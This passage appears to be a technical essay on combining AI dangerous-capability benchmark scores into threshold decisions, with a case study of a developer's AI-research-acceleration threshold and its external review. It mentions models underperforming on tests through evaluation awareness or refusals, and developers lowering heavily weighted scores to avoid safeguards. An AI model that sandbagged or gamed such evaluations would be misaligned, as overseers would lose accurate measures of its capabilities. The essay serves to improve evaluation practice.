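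If the weights are published, a developer can see which tests matter most. One extra point on a test changes the stacked score by the weight of that test's base predictor times the predictor's slope. With slopes of 1 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a 10-point change moves the stacked score by 8 points if it is on the first test and by 2 if it is on the second. A developer would therefore work on the first score, either raising it to advertise its model's skill at hacking or lowering it to avoid further safeguards.

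Either way, the developer can change the score without changing the capability that the score used to indicate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. In the earlier cyber-range example, predictors A and B had weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the combination had a typical error of 4.5 points. Suppose developers make their next four models do worse on A's test, which lowers A's predictions by 15 points but leaves B's predictions and the models' range results unchanged. With the old weights, the typical error rises to 12.8 points. The evaluator can't discover this and refit the weights until someone runs the range on the new models, and by then developers can start working on B's test.

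A developer might lower a heavily weighted score without intending to mislead anyone, for example by training its model to refuse more virology questions to prevent misuse. Refusals can easily lower a score, as gpt-oss's 0 on biological threats shows. Removing some of the relevant training data may be less effective. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

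Keeping the weights secret would make them harder to exploit, but outsiders could not check them. A reasonable compromise is for the evaluator to fix the weights before she tests a model and publish them afterwards. Developers could still use the published weights to guess the next set, so she would need new private questions for the heavily weighted tests.

### What disagreement can reveal

Comparing the base predictions can reveal contamination, for example when a model scores very well on an old public test and badly on a new private one. SecureBio made this kind of comparison with an updated virology test designed to be harder to solve by shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which is good evidence that shortcuts were not inflating its score on the old one.

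We can't detect an error that affects both tests equally by measuring how much they disagree, because the error cancels when we subtract one prediction from the other. In the example with ten predictions, the typical difference between any two is 8.9 points whether the shared error is 0 or 30. The scores on the two versions of the virology test could agree perfectly and both be too low, for example because the model underperformed on both.

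To measure a shared error, an evaluator has to change its cause and run the same test again. She can compare the model with and without safeguards, or before and after further training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The difference shows how much that cause lowered the score, at least on that test. For evaluation awareness, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends rewriting tests to look like ordinary use. If the score changes, the model's recognition of the original test was probably affecting it. If the score stays the same, the model may already have been performing at its full ability, or it may have recognised the rewritten test too.

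## From a combined score to a decision about a danger threshold

After dealing with refusals, contamination and weak elicitation, an evaluator still has to use the scores to decide whether the model has reached a danger threshold. Stacking produces a weighted average fitted by squared error, which is a reasonable way to estimate a single quantity but can be a bad way to make a yes-or-no decision.

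### When an average hides the danger

Suppose a model scores 0.95 for hacking, 0.20 for biology and 0.20 for chemistry, on a scale where 0.5 is the danger threshold. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the combined score is 0.19 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.35, well below the threshold. But the hacking score alone is far above it, and an attacker who wants to break into a power company doesn't need the model to know biology or chemistry.

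Even a perfect hacking score would raise the combined score only to 0.36. When the other domains score zero, a domain needs a weight of at least 0.5 to reach the threshold, and at most two domains can have weights that large.

The highest score is more informative than the average because hacking, biology and chemistry are different abilities, and any one of them may be enough to cause severe harm. If the three scores were noisy measurements of the same ability, 0.35 could be a sensible estimate and 0.95 an outlier.

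When an attack requires several skills, the lowest score matters. An evaluator can combine the two rules by taking the lowest score within each route to harm and then the highest of those results. Suppose one route needs two skills on which the model scores 0.95 and 0.10, and another needs two on which it scores 0.60 and 0.70. The lowest scores are 0.10 and 0.60, so the result is 0.60. Using the highest score overall, 0.95, would exaggerate the danger, because the model scores only 0.10 on the other skill that route requires.

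### False alarms

With the maximum, every extra domain gives a harmless model another chance to cross the threshold by luck. Suppose each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A harmless model has a true score of 0.3 in all three domains, and a specialist has true scores of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.20. The table compares the weighted average, the maximum, and separate thresholds that are stricter for biology and chemistry, where an evaluator may consider the worst outcomes more severe.

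| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarm for the harmless model | Specialist missed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of at least 0.5 | 0.04% | 99.4% |
| Maximum of at least 0.5 | 6.7% | under 0.01% |
| At least 0.6 in hacking, or 0.4 in biology or chemistry | 29.3% | 0.02% |

The weighted average almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses nearly every specialist. With ten domains instead of three, the maximum would raise a false alarm for a harmless model 21% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.557 would reduce this to 5%, but the evaluator would then miss a third of the models whose true score is 0.6 in one domain, up from 16% at the original threshold.

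Running the tests again helps more than moving the threshold. Averaging four independent runs halves the standard deviation to 0.05, and the false alarm rate for ten domains falls to about 0.03%. Averaging doesn't reduce any error that all the runs share.

Separate thresholds also let a developer respond to a false alarm about biology with safeguards for biology alone, which may inconvenience vaccine researchers but not programmers. An alarm based on a single combined number doesn't show which safeguards to strengthen.

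Stacking can still be useful within each domain. An evaluator could fit one set of weights to predict results on a cyber range and another to predict results in a laboratory trial, then compare each stacked score with its own threshold. But each set of weights needs its own target column, and in biology hardly any models have a trial result.

### Overestimates and underestimates

Squared error penalises a prediction that is ten points too high as much as one that is ten points too low. A safety team usually doesn't see these errors as equally bad. An overestimate of capability may delay a release or make a model refuse legitimate work, while an underestimate may give criminals access to a dangerous model.

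Suppose an underestimate costs k times as much per point as an overestimate. If the evaluator raises her prediction by one point, she saves k whenever the target is above it and loses 1 whenever the target is below it. Raising it is worthwhile until

k × P(target above prediction) = P(target below prediction).

At that point the chance that the target is below the prediction is k / (k + 1). With k = 9 this is 0.9, so she should predict the 90th percentile of what the model might achieve instead of the average. Statisticians fit such predictions by replacing squared error with quantile loss, which penalizes each point of underestimate by 0.9 and each point of overestimate by 0.1.

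This changes the weights as well as the level of the prediction. In an invented example with five reference models, predictor P is close for four but badly underestimates the fifth, while the more cautious predictor Q overestimates all five. Errors are again target minus prediction, so a positive error is an underestimate.

| Reference model | P's error | Q's error | Combined error, squared-error weights | Combined error, 90th-percentile weights |
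|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −10 | −5.9 | −7.5 |
| 2 | −5 | −10 | −5.9 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −5 | −30 | −9.3 | −17.5 |
| 4 | −5 | −30 | −9.3 | −17.5 |
| 5 | 20 | −20 | 13.1 | 0 |

Minimising squared error gives P a weight of 0.83 and Q a weight of 0.17. Minimising the quantile loss gives each of them 0.5. The new weights make the predictions for the first four models worse, but the prediction for the fifth is no longer too low. If the penalty is 9 for each point of underestimation and 1 for each point of overestimation, the total penalty falls from 148 to 50.

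However, this result depends entirely on the fifth model. Without it, P gets all the weight under both losses. Among 24 reference models, only two or three would normally lie above the 90th percentile, so weights fitted to an upper quantile depend heavily on a few unusual models. With so little data, it is probably better to fit the weights by squared error (or use equal weights) and then add a one-sided conformal margin for underestimates.

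If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should raise the alarm whenever the chance that the model has reached the danger threshold is more than 10%. Suppose the threshold is completing 50% of a cyber range, the model's stacked score is 40%, and the score's errors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The chance that the model has reached the threshold is then about 16%, so the evaluator should raise the alarm even though the stacked score is below the threshold.

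The number nine is a judgement about how much worse one mistake is than the other, and cross-validation cannot supply it. Someone has to choose it before seeing the scores, because otherwise it is only an excuse for the answer they prefer.

### Weights that people set by hand

In practice, people who combine dangerous-capability scores choose the weights themselves. A 2025 frontier risk report gave equal weight to each group of tests. A 2026 assessment pipeline for the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI has a weight that the user sets.

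Equal group weights stop the subject with the most tests from dominating, but the combined score then depends heavily on how the tests are grouped. If biology and chemistry form one group and hacking another, hacking gets half the weight. Splitting biology and chemistry into separate groups reduces hacking's weight to a third, although the tests are the same.

User-set weights have the advantage of being openly judgements, but they can also decide the outcome. If a model scores 0.95 in one domain and 0.20 in another, the weighted average reaches 0.5 when the first domain's weight is at least 0.4. Two users who set that weight at 0.35 and 0.45 would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.

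Fitted weights would still require this judgement, because someone would have to choose the target. But fitting them would also produce a record of how well they predicted that target, which hand-set weights lack unless someone checks them against a target too.

### Anthropic's index and the acceleration threshold

The closest real case of using a combined score to decide about a danger threshold involves Anthropic and the automation of AI research. The score was a capability index, not a stacked score, but it raised many of the same problems.

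Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. A developer can reach it by either of two routes. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
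- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a year of normal progress multiplies training compute by 3 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, for a combined factor of 9. At double the rate, the combined factor for a year would be 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

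A general index is more relevant to this threshold than to one for biological weapons, because this threshold is about aggregate capabilities. Anthropic measures how fast its models' scores rise on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses that rate as the evidence for the first condition.

#### The evidence before November

Anthropic first tried to show that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was low in its February risk report. Its argument relied partly on a staff survey about how useful its models were. METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause such a catastrophe, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR based its agreement partly on later evaluations, and recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators.

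In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic still judged that it had not met the doubling threshold, but with less confidence than before (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The report also disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 gained only 1.5 points on the index but improved sharply on a test of whether it could substitute for researchers.

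At the recent growth rate of about 29 points a year, 1.5 points is less than three weeks of progress. Anyone who watched only the index could have missed the change, and averaging the index with the substitution test would have diluted it. Anthropic's threshold handles this better because either route is enough to meet it.

The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more uncertain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

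The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either the index or the other evidence. The estimate was "less than 2", but readers who saw only that phrase could easily have thought that it was not close to the threshold.

#### METR's reviews

METR investigated for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. It conducted around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

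*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded that, for "well specified tasks", Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

On the index alone, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval loosely as a probability distribution, the chance of a factor of at least 2 is around 40%. This is much more than the 10% at which someone who considered a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would act. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not cover the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, and both affect the answer:

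| Choice of data or assumptions | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Without the recent internal models | about 1.7 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The second figure comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which argues that the internal models make continuing acceleration look more likely than a single jump with the release of Mythos. Outsiders who saw only released models therefore had weaker evidence than Anthropic did.

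The range from 1.1 to 2.9 arises because growth measured on an index depends on how the index is scaled. If a developer's best model scores 100, 110, 120 and 140 in four successive years, growth seems to double in the last year, from 10 points to 20. But if the index overstates how hard the newest benchmarks are compared with the older ones, the last step may be worth only 11 points. The models would still be in the same order, but growth would have risen by a factor of 1.1, not 2. According to Brinsa, most of METR's alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone were not enough to show which scale was right.

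METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility for Mythos Preview, that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks and so gets higher scores than Epoch AI would. Running the same tests on every developer's models, with similar elicitation, would help decide between these explanations.

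Anthropic made relatively slow progress for part of the period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress achieved without much help from AI, so a doubling relative to a slow period would not be enough.

#### What caused the acceleration

The index can show that progress has sped up, but not why. Graphs of it would look the same whether AI agents had caused the speed-up or Anthropic had independently found a better training method.

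nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests such an alternative. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. The second change could therefore be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, reaching Anthropic later. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matches the published points quite well.

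METR had more evidence than these published points. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR stressed that this estimate was uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. This mixed explanation is compatible with much of nostalgebraist's argument, since better training could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have sustained it.

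Staff reports of higher productivity are also weaker evidence than they appear. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them work about 12 times faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Neither figure measures how fast the models themselves improve.

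Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a 12-fold gain for researchers could only double the pace of progress. Anthropic's example of 3-fold gains in compute and algorithms illustrates the first step. Together these gains give 9-fold progress in a year, so doubling the pace would give 9² = 81-fold. If compute still grew 3-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, or 3³, so algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast.

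Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and this doesn't increase just because they work faster. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, in the sense that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute),

then tripling the rate with the same experiment compute takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra gets a range of about 4 to 9 under her own assumptions, and raises it to around 10 because new ideas become harder to find as research speeds up. This makes the polls roughly consistent with a doubling. It doesn't make them good evidence of one, because the calculation depends on an assumed formula and METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

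Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted material. From the public report, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's formal verdict on the August risk report was more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

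These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to give a warning before the risk becomes high. Faster research could lead to dangerous models later, even if current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer can therefore cross the threshold while the risk is still low.

#### The redactions and the later decision

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and indicate where the redactions mattered.

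The reason for withholding the evidence is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to a competitor. But withholding it makes the index more prominent in the public argument than it was in METR's own. Readers can examine the 1.9 figure and the alternative estimates, but they have to take METR's word that the hidden evidence supports a similar figure and that AI is the main cause.

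Anthropic announced its own decision in the prospectus for its planned public share offering. On November 2 it wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on November 10 it wrote that it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had written that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

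The two documents are compatible because Anthropic's policy allows it to act on expected progress, and benchmark results can only come after the research that produced them. Waiting for the index to show a clear doubling could mean acting several models too late. But nobody can check an expectation against results that don't exist yet, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

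Once a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and more thorough alignment assessments. In its November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

#### What the index was evidence for

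The index was evidence that Anthropic's models had been improving faster on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. Every further step in the decision needed something else:

| Claim | What the index contributed | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress has doubled | A growth factor of about 1.9 on benchmarks | A suitable baseline, and results from open-ended work |
| Automation is a substantial cause | Only the timing of the speed-up | Data on compute, staff and training methods, and on how AI changes research |
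| Progress will double or accelerate further | A trend to extrapolate | Forecasts for future models and a study of possible bottlenecks |
| A model could replace the research staff | A rough indication of general ability | Direct tests of researchers' work |
| The risk of catastrophe is low | Very little | Evidence about models' behaviour, access and safeguards |

Stacking would not have filled these gaps. To fit weights for the second claim, an evaluator would need many past cases where someone knew how much of an acceleration AI had caused. METR had only one acceleration at one company, and a subjective estimate of 80%. Stacking could have helped with a narrower question, such as how well the benchmarks in the index predict performance on realistic research tasks, if enough older models had been tested on both.

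### A statement that the numbers could support

Suppose an evaluator has used five quick cyber tests to predict how a new model, M, will do on a slow cyber range, R. Her developer has agreed to run R on any model that might complete 60% of it. With invented numbers, she could responsibly write:

> We predict that M would complete 44% of the steps on range R, a simulated company network with no human defenders. The prediction is for one attempt with 10 million tokens, using a version of M trained not to refuse. It is a weighted average of predictions from five cyber tests. We fitted the weights to 24 reference models from six developers, released between January 2025 and September 2026, leaving out one developer at a time. We then refitted everything to earlier models only and predicted the 12 newest. Eight of the 12 did better than predicted, and the largest error was 26 percentage points,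 so our working range for M is 18% to 70%. We attach no confidence level to this range because M is newer than every reference model. All the models had the same tools, prompts and token limit, and we did not train any of them further to improve their scores. M did not pass any test that all the reference models had failed. The prediction does not cover networks with active defenders, new kinds of attack, biology or chemistry, M's propensities, or the safeguards on the released version.

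From the same numbers, a less careful evaluator might write:

> In a cross-validated assessment based on 24 frontier models and five independent evaluations, M scored 44%, well below the danger threshold of 60%. We are 95% confident that M cannot carry out a serious cyber attack.

The 44% is a prediction of M's score on R, a test M has not taken. The 60% is the level at which the developer agreed to run R, and nobody has shown that a model below it is harmless. The five tests may share errors even if five organisations ran them. The 95% has no basis, because the largest error on 12 newer models does not provide a confidence level for the next one. Also, no interval for R could cover every serious cyber attack.

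The two statements also lead to different decisions. In the first, the top of the working range is 70%, which is above 60%, so the developer has to run R. The second suggests releasing M without further tests.
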